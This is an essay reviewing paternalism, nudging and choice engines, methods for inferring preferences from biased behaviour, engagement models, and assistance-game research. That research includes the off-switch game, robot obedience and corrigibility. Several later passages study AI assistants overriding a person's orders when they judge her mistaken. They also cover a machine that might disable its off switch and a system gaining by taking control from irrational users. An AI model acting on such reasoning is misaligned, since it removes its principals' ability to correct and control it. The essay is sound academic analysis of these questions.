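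In one real case, the statistician Leonard Savage held two preferences that his own theory of rational choice doesn't allow together. He preferred a certain $500,000 to a gamble with a 10% chance of $2.5 million, an 89% chance of $500,000 and a 1% chance of nothing. He also preferred a 10% chance of $2.5 million to an 11% chance of $500,000. After redescribing the gambles as draws from 100 lottery tickets, he reversed the second preference and felt that he had corrected an error. The theory required him to give up one of the two preferences, but he decided which by consulting his taste again. An outsider who had "corrected" him in advance could easily have changed the first preference instead.

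This is a serious problem for anyone who assumes that people have a complete hidden ranking of their options, but less so for a planner who only claims to correct errors that people would readily admit to. Alice made the standing order to refuse her fast food, so it is clearly her own judgement. The phrase "as judged by themselves" is most doubtful when a planner has to supply the judgement for someone who never expressed one.

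### Doing without an inner agent

The economists Douglas Bernheim and Antonio Rangel stay closer to the choices people make. As Infante and colleagues describe it, their method separates the options, such as cake and fruit, from *ancillary conditions*, such as the layout, which can affect a choice but which the planner treats as irrelevant to what is good for the person. If someone picks fruit over cake under all conditions, the method counts fruit as better for her, but if her choice changes with the conditions, it gives no ranking. The planner can rank more options by discarding choices made when something impaired the person's ability to take in information or to do what she intended.

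Sugden goes further and stops ranking outcomes by preference. His 2004 *opportunity criterion* values people's opportunities to choose, whatever preferences lie behind their choices. Sugden would rather address citizens than the imaginary benevolent planner whom welfare economists usually advise, and the criterion suits that audience. Citizens may know that their choices depend on how options are laid out and still want officials to respect those choices.

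Suppose 100 people eat in the cafeteria. Thirty take fruit wherever it is, 20 take cake wherever it is, and 50 take whatever is in front. Eighty people leave with fruit if it is in front, and 70 leave with cake if the cake is in front instead.

Thaler and Sunstein say the cafeteria director should compare costs and benefits if she can, and they offer some rules of thumb if she can't. Giving people what the majority would choose doesn't work here, because what the majority chooses changes with the layout. She could make customers order before they see the counter, or she could pick the layout that the fewest people reject. For example, if 20 people reach past the fruit when it is in front and 30 reach past the cake when it is in front, she would put the fruit in front. This last rule has a weakness, because inertia also keeps people in arrangements that are bad for them, and Thaler and Sunstein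 themselves explain the power of defaults partly by inertia.

Using Bernheim and Rangel's method, the director learns that fruit is better for 30 people and cake for 20, but learns nothing about the other 50. She then finds that when the cake was in front, a pillar hid the fruit from 25 of those 50. She discards those choices and keeps the ones they made when they could see both. Now fruit is better for 55 people, cake is better for 20, and 25 remain unknown. That is a modest reason to put fruit in front. But she has to decide what counts as an impairment. If she counts hunger, she could discard most of the cake choices and get whatever answer she hoped for.

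By Sugden's criterion, she should keep both foods on sale and within easy reach, but she has no reason to prefer either layout. A follower of Mill might add a sign with the facts about each food. Under Conly's conditions, she could remove the cake only if eating it defeated the customers' own goals and the benefit of removing it outweighed the loss, which is unlikely for an occasional slice.

### What planners cannot know

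The economists Mario Rizzo and Glen Whitman raise a more practical objection, that even a well-meaning planner would need to know people's real goals, how strong each of their biases is, how the biases interact, and what people already do to correct them. For example, Alice might be impatient and exaggerate how dangerous burgers are. If her fear offsets her impatience, a leaflet with accurate figures could leave her eating worse. Or she may already walk home by another street to avoid the burger bar, in which case further pressure would overcorrect. People also differ, so a policy that suits Alice may not suit her neighbour.

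Sunstein replies in *Hayekian behavioral economics* that planners can learn a lot from the choices of people who are consistent, informed, choosing actively, free of biases and paying attention to everything that matters. This would help with fuel costs, for example, which many car buyers overlook. But informed people may also have different preferences. Those who study fuel economy before buying a car probably care more about it, so their choices are an imperfect guide to what everyone else would want with the same information.

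Personal data might fill some of the gap. The records of an assistant that has handled Alice's orders for years could show the Friday pattern, the detour and what she eats when she is rested. No public official could know that much about her. But the records would not show which of these habits she endorses, because they consist mostly of the behaviour that needs interpreting.

Calboli and Engelen distinguish between AI learning what people prefer and learning which nudging techniques work on them. They think personalization could make nudges better respect people's own ends, but public bodies can't simply copy what companies have achieved. Techniques are probably easier to learn than preferences, since every click gives evidence about whether a technique works. Knowing which techniques work on someone is also just as useful to a burger chain as to a dietitian.

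### Choice engines

Sunstein (2024) is fairly optimistic about AI. *Brave New World?* proposes *choice engines*, tools that use information about a person and her preferences to recommend what to choose. At its simplest, a choice engine filters products by what someone asks for, such as a laptop that costs less than $1,200, weighs less than three pounds and runs for eight hours. It can also make up for missing information or for a bias, such as *present bias*, the tendency to give too much weight to immediate costs and benefits. One of Sunstein's examples is a car that costs $800 more than the alternative but saves $8,000 over ten years. The engine could rank the options as good, better and best, or show one as "Best For You" and the others on request.

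Choice engines can be paternalistic to different degrees. One that only lists suitable retirement plans may not be paternalistic at all. A moderately paternalistic one might add extra clicks or an "are you sure?" prompt before someone can choose a plan with high fees, and a highly paternalistic one would forbid the plan. Sunstein wants people to keep a lot of freedom because they care about different things. He sees personalization as a way to help those who need it without bothering those who don't, which a single policy for everyone often fails to do.

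Sunstein tested the idea on ChatGPT in 2024, telling it that he lived in a suburban house and liked large dogs. It listed eight breeds, and he called the answer excellent because it almost perfectly matched his tastes. This is good evidence that a chatbot can narrow down a choice, but not that it can correct a bias, since Sunstein knows a lot about dogs and had no mistake to correct.

The car example is a better test. A buyer who turns down the $8,000 saving may be present-biased, or she may not have another $800. The refusal looks the same in both cases, so a choice engine would have to ask her why. Sunstein also warns that engines may share human biases or have new ones, and that sellers may use them to exploit customers, and he wants legal safeguards against this. In *Algorithmic Harm*, Sunstein and Bar-Gill (2026) add that personalization benefits consumers in many ways but can harm those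 who lack information or have strong biases, who are the people choice engines are supposed to help.

### Hypernudges and algorithmic paternalism

Yeung (2016) is much more worried in *‘Hypernudge’*. A cafeteria counter is the same for everyone and stays as it is, whereas a *hypernudge* uses large amounts of data to tailor the setting in which each person chooses, and can keep adjusting it as she responds. The paper concerns systems that guide people's decisions but leave people to make them. These systems find patterns that nobody would otherwise notice and use them to direct people's attention towards what the designer prefers. That preference may have nothing to do with the person's good, so a hypernudge need not be paternalistic.

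Laitinen and Sahlgren (2021), in *AI Systems and Respect for Human Autonomy*, reply that a personalized, constantly updated recommendation is still a recommendation. What worries them is how much steering goes on and whether people can see it. They do think that even benevolent nudging needs a justification, and they take four conditions for one from earlier work:

- Without interference, the person faces a substantial and preventable harm or loss of benefit.
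- Interfering is highly likely to prevent it.
- The likely benefits outweigh the risks and harms of interfering.
- No less restrictive method would do.

The reasons should also fit the person's reasonable interests, and she should get to hear them if she asks. If Alice had never made her standing order, refusing to order one burger would fail the first condition. Refusing might meet it if she had a habit that endangered her heart, but the assistant would have to try reminders first because they restrict her less. The conditions work well for a single decision like this but are harder to apply to a hypernudge, which may consist of thousands of small adjustments that each seem too trivial to need a justification.

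Hofmann uses the term *algorithmic paternalism* and argues that AI systems can practise every traditional kind of paternalism. Michael Kühler had argued that health apps can't practise paternalism about means or ends because they can't tell whether health is a means or a goal for the user. Hofmann replies that AI systems already predict people's preferences in fields from healthcare to travel. This doesn't fully answer Kühler, because a system could predict every one of Alice's orders without knowing whether she diets for her heart or her looks.

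Hofmann finds algorithmic paternalism distinctive because it seems to have no *pater*, the father in "paternalism". No particular person intends the interference, so Alice has nobody to ask whether it serves her interests or the developer's. This view may excuse companies too easily, since somebody chose the system's goals. Hofmann's analysis is conceptual and relies on an unsystematic literature search, so it can show what forms algorithmic paternalism might take but not how common they are.

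### Does personalization help the case for nudging?

Personalization does answer the complaint that nudges treat different people alike. If the cafeteria replaced its counter with a screen for each customer, the 20 people who always want cake could see cake first and the 30 who always want fruit could see fruit first. But 25 people had no settled preference even after the director discarded the choices she couldn't trust. Better data may not reveal one, because they may not have one. For them, personalization mainly gives the designer more power to decide what they eat.

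It also makes steering harder to notice and resist. Everyone can see the counter and complain about it, whereas Alice sees only her own screen. The freedom to refuse was supposed to make nudging libertarian, but it protects her less once a system has learned what she never refuses. Under the rule that favours the arrangement with the fewest rejections, a system that had learned to get around all her resistance would rank best.

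So personalization weakens the objection that planners know too little but strengthens the objection that they have too much control. The objection about control seems more important whenever someone other than the user sets the goal. If Alice sets the goal herself and can see why the screen shows her what it does, most of that objection disappears.

### Boosting

Some opponents of paternalism would rather *boost* people, or strengthen their own ability to make good choices. The Cosmos Institute's *Brave New Nudge* makes a similar argument in reply to *Liberal AI*, Sunstein's recent defence of choice engines. It argues that the greatest danger of a choice engine is "that it works", because people who are constantly corrected remain formally free but their judgement gradually weakens. This is close to Mill's worry about character.

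Hofmann cites some evidence for this kind of loss, a study of doctors who became worse at assessing cancer in colonoscopies after working with AI. But a specialized visual skill is rather different from judgement about how to live, and few people would become worse at running their lives because an engine picked their refrigerator. Laitinen and Sahlgren also point out that handing over a task can itself be an autonomous choice, especially if it frees time for something that matters more to the person.

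A boost for Alice might teach her to estimate how much salt is in a restaurant meal. She could use the skill anywhere, and her teacher wouldn't need to know how she weighs salt against pleasure, which avoids much of Rizzo and Whitman's objection. But learning takes effort, and the people who most need the skill may not make that effort. The skill also won't help on a Friday evening, when Alice already knows that a burger is salty.

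Alice might learn to order dinner earlier in the day. Infante and colleagues describe a field experiment in which workers chose free snacks to be delivered a week later. For the same delivery time, they picked unhealthy snacks more often when choosing in the late afternoon than after lunch. The experiment can't show which choice was right. An AI system using a nudge would settle that for Alice by choosing when to ask her, while one using a boost would tell her about the pattern and let her decide which hour's choices to trust.

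## What can be inferred from flawed choices: theory and proofs

To decide which of a person's choices to trust when they choose differently at different hours, an assistant needs a way to infer what the person wants from what they choose. Economists have had one since the 1930s, when Paul Samuelson proposed that people's choices reveal their preferences. By this method, if Alice could have had a salad and took a doughnut, she prefers the doughnut. This strict version of revealed preference fails if she chooses the salad over the doughnut on another day, because she can't prefer each food to the other.

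In the 1970s the economist Daniel McFadden modelled the probability of each choice instead. *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rawat and Rust, 2026) traces his formula from economics to machine learning, where researchers arrived at it independently. In this formula for noisy rationality, the odds of choosing one option over another are exp(β × the difference in their value), where β measures how reliably the person chooses the better option. Some writers use β for how random the person is, so a high β can mean opposite things in different papers.

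The formula doesn't specify where the randomness in Alice's choices comes from, so the same curve could fit her orders under two different explanations. The difference matters to anyone trying to serve her. Economists usually assume that she chooses perfectly but reacts to things the observer can't see, such as whether she skipped breakfast. On that view, she wanted the salad on the days she took it. Some machine learning researchers treat the randomness as error. On that view, the salads were mistakes, and a helpful assistant would have brought her a doughnut.

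*Inverse reinforcement learning*, which Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell introduced in 2000, applies similar reasoning to sequences of actions. In ordinary reinforcement learning, a programmer supplies a *reward function*, which scores actions or outcomes, and a machine learns to score well by trial and error. Inverse reinforcement learning starts from someone's behaviour and looks for a reward function that would explain it. This helps when nobody can write the reward function for a task, such as scrambling an egg. A machine that has learned the goal may also cope with situations its teacher never faced, which is harder for one that only copies actions. In what Rawat and Rust believe is the largest published application, Google researchers learned travellers' preferences from 110 million trips and improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%.

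Developers of chatbots commonly use the two-option version of the formula. People compare two replies, A and B, and the developers fit a *reward model*, which gives each reply a score *r*, so that the probability of someone choosing A is 1/(1 + exp(*r*(B) − *r*(A))). They then train the chatbot to produce replies that score highly. Because this method assumes noisy rationality with β = 1, if most raters like flattery, their choices will count as evidence that flattering replies are better.

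### A doughnut four times out of five

Suppose Alice picks a doughnut over a salad 80% of the time. The odds are 4 to 1, so noisy rationality with β = 1 implies that the doughnut is worth ln 4 ≈ 1.39 more to her than the salad. Now suppose temptation adds 2 to the doughnut's pull but nothing to its value. To produce the same choices, the doughnut's pull must still be 1.39 higher than the salad's, so the difference in value is 1.39 − 2 = −0.61, and the salad is worth about 0.61 more to her.

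The data determine only the sum of value and bias. Alice values the salad more if the temptation is above 1.39, and the doughnut more if it is below. Watching her for another year would give a better estimate of the 80% but wouldn't show how much of the 1.39 comes from her values and how much from temptation.

Changing β doesn't solve this either. If β is 0.5 instead of 1, her choices are noisier and the same 80% implies a gap of 2.77, but no positive β puts the salad ahead unless the model also includes temptation. This limits what researchers can achieve by adjusting β in training from human feedback. *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality* (2026) describes methods that fit β to the type of feedback or to the expertise of the person giving it. It argues that lowering β for a whole scenario that tends to provoke a bias also discounts feedback from people who avoided the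 bias. Setting β separately for each piece of feedback could avoid this. But a lower β only makes a biased comparison count for less, and if most raters share the bias, there may be too little unbiased feedback to outweigh it.

Mathematical work on how wrong a model of the person can be reaches similar conclusions. *Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) shows that noisy rationality tolerates many kinds of error, while the assumption that people always choose optimally tolerates none. *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification* (2024) finds that noisy rationality tolerates any error in β, but that for a wide class of models, even a tiny error about how much the person discounts the future removes the guarantee of learning something close to her true reward function. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement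 Learning* (2024) finds that none of the three main models in the field is robust to small general disturbances in behaviour. These are worst-case results, so a slightly wrong model may still do well in practice. They are most worrying for someone like Alice, whose mistakes have a lot to do with impatience.

### Inferring the mistakes too

Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman (2016), in *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents*, build likely mistakes into their model of how people choose and infer them together with the preferences. The people they model can have false beliefs, such as thinking a closed restaurant is open. These people can also discount the future hyperbolically, so that a reward *d* steps away counts for 1/(1 + *kd*) of its value, where *k* measures impatience.

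With *k* = 1 and time measured in days, $100 on day 30 is worth 100/31 ≈ $3.23 on day 0, and $110 on day 31 is worth 110/32 ≈ $3.44, so the person plans to wait for the larger sum. On day 30, the $100 is worth its full value and the $110 is worth only 110/2 = $55, so she takes the $100. A *naive* person doesn't foresee this reversal, but a *sophisticated* one does and plans around it. In one of Evans and colleagues' examples, the shortest way to a vegetarian café passes a doughnut shop. The naive person sets out for the café and ends up eating doughnuts, while the sophisticated person takes a longer route to avoid the shop.

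Evans and colleagues interpret a walk by starting with a wide range of possible combinations of preferences, beliefs, impatience and noise, then using Bayes' rule to give more weight to the combinations that make the walk likely. If a naive person heads for the café but stops for doughnuts, she probably values the café more, since she set out for it, but not much more, since she didn't keep going. The longer route is harder to interpret. If it also leads to a noodle shop that happens to be closed, she may have wanted noodles and settled for the café.

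In the most interesting case that Evans and colleagues study, someone eats doughnuts on two walks and takes the long way to the café on a third. Their model, which allows for time inconsistency, gives a 59% probability that she prefers the café. Under a model without time inconsistency, the inference is that she prefers doughnuts and the third walk is noise. They also showed the three walks to 50 people, and 54% thought she preferred the café.

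This is modest support, since the 54% had a margin of error of 7 points, which includes an even split. Agreement with people shows that the method can reproduce ordinary judgement, which may be mistaken. Evans and colleagues say the field needs a better standard than people's guesses. They also chose to treat the person's values before discounting as her real preferences. Someone who thinks immediate pleasure deserves extra weight could accept the same fitted model and still bring her doughnuts.

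### Why behaviour alone is not enough

Even a perfectly rational person's behaviour fits many reward functions. Adding 10 to the value of every meal changes none of Alice's choices, and some subtler changes also leave her behaviour the same as long as her surroundings don't change. Rawat and Rust explain that this ambiguity can cause trouble when the surroundings do change, for example if a self-driving car learns from city drivers and then has to drive in the country. But researchers can recover a rational person's reward function up to a constant if they observe her in two sufficiently different environments and know how each environment works and how much she discounts the future.

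Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, prove that irrational people pose a problem that more observation can't solve. They describe a person with two unknowns, a reward function R and a *planner* p, which turns her goals into actions and contains all her biases. Together these produce her *policy* π, or what she would do in every possible situation:

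p(R) = π

They then assume that the observer already knows π perfectly. The observer can predict everything Alice will ever do, including how she would react to any experiment, and only has to split π into a planner p and a reward function R. But if p can be any planner, every reward function fits π, because a planner can always ignore R and output π.

Suppose Alice eats doughnuts at work and salad at home. Three of the explanations that fit are absurd, and Armstrong and Mindermann call them degenerate:

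- Alice wants nothing. Her reward is always 0, and her planner would produce the same meals whatever the rewards were.
- Alice is perfectly rational. Her reward is 1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the highest immediate reward.
- Alice is perfectly anti-rational. Her reward is −1 for whatever she does and 0 for anything else, and her planner picks the action with the lowest immediate reward.

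A system that can't rule out any reward function can't guarantee good results. *Regret* is the difference between the best outcome the system could have achieved for Alice and the one it did achieve. Armstrong and Mindermann borrow a 2017 theorem by Tom Everitt and colleagues: whatever the system does, its regret under some reward function is at least half the largest regret possible.

To see why it is half, suppose one food is worth +1 to Alice and the other −1, and the system can't determine which is which. If it always orders doughnuts and she likes salad, she gets −1 instead of +1 each time, a regret of 2. If it alternates, she averages 0 instead of +1, a regret of 1 whichever food she likes. No other plan has a lower worst-case regret. The bound limits only what the system can guarantee, so a system that picked one food could still pick the one she likes.

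Preferring simpler explanations, as scientists do, doesn't rule out the degenerate ones. Armstrong and Mindermann measure an explanation's simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces it. Applying the planner to the reward function in any explanation that fits reproduces Alice's behaviour, so the program for that explanation can't be much shorter than the shortest program for her behaviour. Each degenerate explanation needs only that shortest program plus a few lines of code, so these explanations are among the simplest that fit. Counting a program's running time as well as its length doesn't rule them out either.

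Simplicity also doesn't distinguish a sensible explanation from its opposite. If we take the best possible account of Alice's goals and biases, reverse all her goals, and then make the planner pursue the opposite of whatever goals it has, the two reversals cancel out. The new account predicts exactly the same behaviour and is barely longer, but a system that relied on it would work against everything she wants.

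Armstrong and Mindermann also conjecture that the sensible explanation is much more complex than the degenerate ones, because it has to include many details about biases. For example, people will pay different amounts for goods after thinking about the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. The conjecture is plausible but hard to make precise, partly because a program's length depends on the programming language. One could invent a language in which the right explanation is a single character. The argument about reversed goals is more secure because it only requires a language in which reversing something takes little code.

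### What has to be assumed

People often work out what others want and agree with each other about it. Armstrong and Mindermann's result applies to people too, so besides observation and simplicity, people must be relying on beliefs about what others are likely to want and what counts as a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call these beliefs *normative assumptions*. The theorem shows that somebody has to supply such assumptions for machines to learn preferences, not that machines can't learn them.

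One option is to use judgements that people share. If nearly everyone thinks the walker who stopped for doughnuts gave in to temptation, a system could adopt that view. This assumes that common opinion about mistakes is right, but opinions vary. In 1984, the psychologist Joan Miller found that Americans and Indians explained the same behaviour in systematically different ways. In 1974, Paul Slovic and Amos Tversky found that people disagreed about the rational answer to the Allais paradox, the pair of choices between gambles that tripped up Savage, and that some changed their minds after hearing an argument.

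Asking Alice what she wants still requires an assumption, because talking is also behaviour and what she says is already part of π. A perfectly anti-rational Alice would say the opposite of what she wants. Nobody seriously thinks she does that, but using her stated preferences assumes that she usually knows what she wants and tries to say so. This is much more believable than assuming that she never makes mistakes, though she may exaggerate how much she likes salad when her doctor asks.

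A system can also combine several kinds of feedback, such as choices, corrections and later ratings. Suppose Alice's ratings the next morning imply that the salad was worth 0.61 more than the doughnut, while her choices imply a pull of 1.39 towards the doughnut. These point in opposite directions, so they are 2 apart, which matches the temptation in the earlier example. That calculation assumes the morning ratings are accurate. If guilt lowers her ratings of doughnuts, she may have been less tempted than the calculation suggests. Extra feedback helps to separate value from bias only if somebody decides which kind to trust, or at least how each kind goes wrong.

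*Supervised Reward Inference* (2025) proposes learning how people turn goals into actions from cases where the goals are known. Tennis is a natural example. Rawat and Rust describe a study that assumed professional players wanted to win each game they served. The researchers could then attribute poor choices of where to serve to mistaken beliefs. Applying lessons from such cases to Alice's dinner assumes that she makes similar mistakes there, and dinner has no score against which to check that assumption.

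Another possibility is to look at how a person decides as well as what she does. Armstrong and Mindermann imagine a poker player with a strong hand who bets against a confident opponent. She may want his money and have worked out from the cards that she will probably win. Or she may want to charm him by losing, and have concluded from his confidence that she will lose. The same bet is consistent with opposite goals. Someone who could see the steps of her reasoning could tell which goal she had, but only if they knew what each step meant, and nobody can yet read a human brain like that.

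Researchers can also relax the assumption that people always choose in the same way. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) infers preferences from someone who is still learning what is good. This approach suits a newcomer trying the restaurants in a town, whose early choices are weak evidence of her tastes. It fits Alice's Fridays less well, because she has known for years how she will feel afterwards.

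Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, ask whether a system could detect a bias by intervening. Suppose 40% of restaurant meals in a town are good, and a customer remembers every good meal correctly but remembers half of the bad ones as good. He then remembers 0.4 + 0.5 × 0.6 = 70% of meals as good. Biechy and colleagues prove that he will behave exactly like an unbiased customer who learns in the same way in a town where 70% of meals really are good. Someone who sees only his choices can therefore do no better than guess whether he is biased.

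Confirmation bias is different because it depends on what the person already believes. If a system arranges enough bad meals in a row at a restaurant a customer already trusts, an unbiased customer will give up on it, while one who keeps explaining the bad meals away will go back. Biechy and colleagues prove that a finite run of bad meals is enough to tell the two apart with as little error as the observer wants, as long as the customer starts out confident enough. The proof assumes that the system knows which meals are bad. This is reasonable for burnt food but not for a choice between doughnuts and salad. To run this test on Alice, an assistant would also have to arrange several bad meals for her.

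Getting the reward function right doesn't settle how to use it. If a person is irrational, a system that only maximizes her reward may gain by taking control away from her. Armstrong and Mindermann present this as "the darker side" of an argument that robots shouldn't always obey people who make mistakes.

### When longer visits are worse

Feeds have the doughnut problem on a large scale, because platforms see how long people stay but not how much of that time they wanted to spend. Kleinberg and colleagues formalize this with their model of an impulsive and a reflective self. While a user is interested, each item in the feed, such as a video, is worth *v* on average to her reflective self. Whether or not she is interested, each item also takes time she could have spent on something else worth *W* to her. After each item, she stays interested with probability *q*. Once she loses interest,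 her reflective self wants to leave, but her impulsive self continues to the next item with probability *p*.

A visit therefore has a wanted part and an unwanted part. The wanted part lasts 1/(1 − *q*) items on average, and each is worth *v* − W. The unwanted part lasts *p*/(1 − *p*) items, and each costs W. Adding them up gives:

Length of visit = 1/(1 − *q*) + *p*/(1 − *p*)

Value to the user = (*v* − W)/(1 − *q*) − *p*W/(1 − *p*)

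If the value would be negative, the reflective self stays away and both numbers are 0. In the table, *v* = 2, W = 1 and *q* = 0.8, so each visit has five wanted items. The content gets steadily harder to put down across the table.

| *p* | Unwanted items | Length of visit | Value to the user |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 5 | 5 |
| 0.5 | 1 | 6 | 4 |
| 0.8 | 4 | 9 | 1 |
| 5/6 | 5 | 10 | 0 |
| 0.9 | She stays away | 0 | 0 |

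Each unwanted item makes the visit one item longer and reduces its value to the user by 1. A platform that raises *p* to lengthen visits will do best just before the user quits, when the value to her is exactly 0. Its data would show visit length rising steadily, then dropping sharply.

Better content can produce a visit of the same length. With *p* = 0 and *q* = 0.9, a visit also lasts ten items, but the user wants all of them and the value is 10. We can infer only the sum of wanted and unwanted time from the length of a visit, just as we can infer only the sum of value and temptation from Alice's orders.

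A low *p* isn't always best, because content that is hard to put down may also be more enjoyable. If *v* rises to 2 + 0.8*p* in the example, the value to the user peaks at 6 when *p* = 0.5. But visits keep getting longer until *p* is about 0.9, where they last between 13 and 14 items and the value has fallen back to 0.

Kleinberg and colleagues prove that when the longest visits aren't the best ones, the content that produces them must be harder to put down or must hold the user's interest for longer while giving her less per item, like a series of instructional videos where one short video would have done. The second can happen even to someone with no impulsive self. They also prove that maximizing engagement works well if no content is very hard to put down and all of it is about equally valuable. Engagement is therefore a reasonable guide on some platforms, but the length of visits doesn't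 show which ones.

Other evidence can help. If visits last ten items and users say they wanted five, the other five are unwanted and *p* must be 5/6. A platform could also insert breaks and see who leaves, or check whether people visit less often as their visits get longer. Minimizing unwanted time would be a mistake, though, since someone who never visits has none. Surveys produce far less data than clicks, so Kleinberg and colleagues suggest using them mainly to find out where engagement can be trusted. All of this still assumes that the reflective self answers the survey.

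*The Burden of Interactive Alignment with Inconsistent Preferences* (2025) models a user whose reflective self decides whether to engage and whose impulsive self decides for how long. In that model, whether she engages is better evidence of what she wants than how long she stays.

A platform may be able to reduce some of the harm without measuring value. *The Fault in Our Recommendations* (2024) studies a system that learns users' tastes from what they choose. Ranking items by expected engagement can greatly reduce the value users get, because the system keeps showing popular items and never discovers the niche ones they would have loved. Mixing in niche items early on gives nearly the best possible results for both value and engagement if the platform is patient enough. This works for undiscovered tastes because users' choices eventually reveal them, but the platform still wouldn't learn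 which items users keep choosing despite getting little value from them.

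## Assistance games: when should a machine depart from an order?

The methods for inferring preferences mostly treat the machine as an onlooker. An assistant also acts, and the person it works for can correct it, teach it and give it orders. *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) models this as a game between a person and a machine, now usually called an *assistance game*. Both players receive the same reward, which depends on preferences that only the person knows. The machine starts with a probability for each set of preferences she might have and updates these probabilities as it sees what she does.

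The machine tries to satisfy her wants, not adopt them as its own. If it learns that she likes coffee in the morning, its goal is for her to have coffee, not to get some for itself. It does this better the more it knows about her, so nobody has to program it separately to watch her or ask questions. She also has a reason to teach it, even if she has to give something up to do so.

In one example, a person makes two office supplies, and then a machine makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. Suppose a paperclip is worth 0.51 to her and a staple 0.49. Working alone, she would make two paperclips. If the machine treats this as an ordinary choice and knows nothing else about her, it learns only that she prefers paperclips, so it makes 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she makes one of each instead, she loses 0.02, but the machine infers that she values them about equally and makes 50 of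 each, worth 50. So even a perfectly rational person may do well to choose something other than what she likes best.

### The off switch

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) analyzes when such a machine would let a person turn it off. The machine can act at once, turn itself off, or propose an action and wait for her to allow it or turn the machine off.

Suppose an assistant could order Alice a dinner that has a 70% chance of being worth +10 to her and a 30% chance of being worth −10. Ordering it at once is worth 7 − 3 = 4 on average. If Alice always decides correctly, waiting for her decision is worth 7 on average, because she would stop the order whenever it was bad. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that waiting for a rational person is never worse than the alternatives, and is strictly better if the action might be either good or bad for her.

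The value of waiting depends on how often Alice decides wrongly. If she is wrong 20% of the time, waiting is worth 0.8 × 7 − 0.2 × 3 = 5, which is more than the 4 from ordering without asking. If she is wrong 40% of the time, waiting is worth only 3, so the assistant does better by not asking. The two options are equal at 30%, which is also the assistant's own chance of being wrong. A machine that is certain of what she wants will wait for her only if she never makes mistakes.

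A machine is sometimes right to ignore a person. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues give the example of a car taking a toddler to preschool, which shouldn't offer the child an off switch. They also warn against simply making machines more uncertain, since a machine that is too unsure of what people want is ineffective. In their model, the machine can learn about a person's preferences only from that person's decision about the switch. If it had other sources, it might disable the switch, consult those sources and then decide for itself.

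### Obeying orders or acting on preferences

*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) compares two machines that receive an order from a person at every step. One always carries it out. The other uses all her orders so far to estimate her preferences, then does whatever is best by that estimate, even if she ordered something else. The *autonomy advantage* is how much better off she is, on average, than if the machine had followed every order. For the obedient machine it is always zero, because that machine does follow every order.

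Milli and colleagues prove that the best possible machine, which has a correct model of the person giving it orders, never has a negative autonomy advantage. They also prove that this machine obeys every order only if she is perfectly rational. If she is, each order rules out all the preferences under which a different action would have been better, so the machine has no reason to do anything else. If she makes mistakes, the machine eventually learns her preferences well enough to recognize her mistakes, and from then on it follows only her good orders.

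The less rational a person is, the more she can gain from a machine that corrects her. But her orders are also weaker evidence of what she wants, so the machine learns more slowly. In simulations with ten possible actions at each step, the autonomy advantage rose more slowly for people who made more mistakes but ended up higher.

The simulated people were noisily rational, so their mistakes averaged out over time. A regular lapse like Alice's Friday burgers wouldn't average out, and it could make the autonomy advantage negative.

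### Who prevails

Suppose an assistant is 90% sure that Alice prefers dish A, and she orders B. Bringing the wrong dish is equally bad either way. If the assistant assumes that she orders the wrong dish 20% of the time, the chance that she really wants B is

(0.1 × 0.8) / (0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2) ≈ 31%

so it overrides her and brings A. If it assumes that she makes mistakes 5% of the time, the chance is about 68% and it obeys.

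| Assumed error rate | Chance that she wants B | Dish it brings |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 100% | B |
| 5% | 68% | B |
| 10% | 50% | Either |
| 20% | 31% | A |
| 50% | 10% | A |

Alice, her order and the earlier evidence are the same in every row, so whether the assistant follows the order depends on the assumed error rate. Her past choices alone aren't enough to determine that rate. The more confident the assistant already is about what she prefers, the lower the error rate at which it overrides her. If the earlier evidence made it 99% sure that she preferred A, it would override her at any assumed error rate above 1%.

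If Alice orders B again, the chance that she wants it rises from 31% to 64%, assuming a 20% error rate, and the assistant complies. But this calculation treats the two orders as independent. If she is tired and craving a burger both times, the second order adds little evidence of what she wants.

One mistake may also be worse than the other. At 31%, the assistant should still obey if wrongly refusing B would be more than 2.25 times as bad for her as wrongly bringing it. Someone who hates being overruled might well feel that way, but the assistant will account for this only if its model of her preferences includes how she feels about being overruled.

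Milli and colleagues suggest a method that depends less on the error rate. Their machine uses *maximum likelihood*, picking the preferences that make Alice's orders most probable and ignoring what it believed beforehand. They prove that its actions stay the same whatever level of random error it assumes, which isn't true of the best possible machine. It is also at least as likely to obey a first order as any other machine that infers preferences. In the dinner example, it would bring B at any assumed error rate below 50%. But this method discards the evidence behind the 90%, which might be years of her earlier orders.

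### When the model leaves something out

An assistant that is wrong about which things a person cares about can do more damage than one that is wrong about how often the person makes mistakes. Suppose Alice orders an expensive, bland soup because it is low in salt, but her assistant's model covers only price and taste. No preferences about price and taste would explain her order, so the assistant treats it as a mistake and brings a cheaper, tastier soup. In Milli and colleagues' simulations, machines whose models lacked features that mattered to the person disobeyed too much, and people could end up worse off than with a machine that always obeyed.

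Extra features, by contrast, made the machine obey more often, because irrelevant details such as the colour of the bowl gave it more ways to make sense of an odd order. It still eventually reached the highest possible autonomy advantage. Designers who don't know what matters to people should therefore include too many features rather than too few.

Milli and colleagues also tested a machine with a trial period, during which it obeys the first ten orders while checking whether its model can explain each one separately. If the model fails too often, the machine keeps obeying. This machine did better than one without a trial when the model was missing features, and equally well when nothing was missing.

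Carey (2017) points out in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* that a trial like this can miss other faults. For example, an assistant's software might store the regular and low-salt versions of a soup as the same item. During the trial, the assistant passes on Alice's orders exactly as she gives them, and its predictions appear perfect. When it chooses for itself afterwards, it orders the regular version every time.

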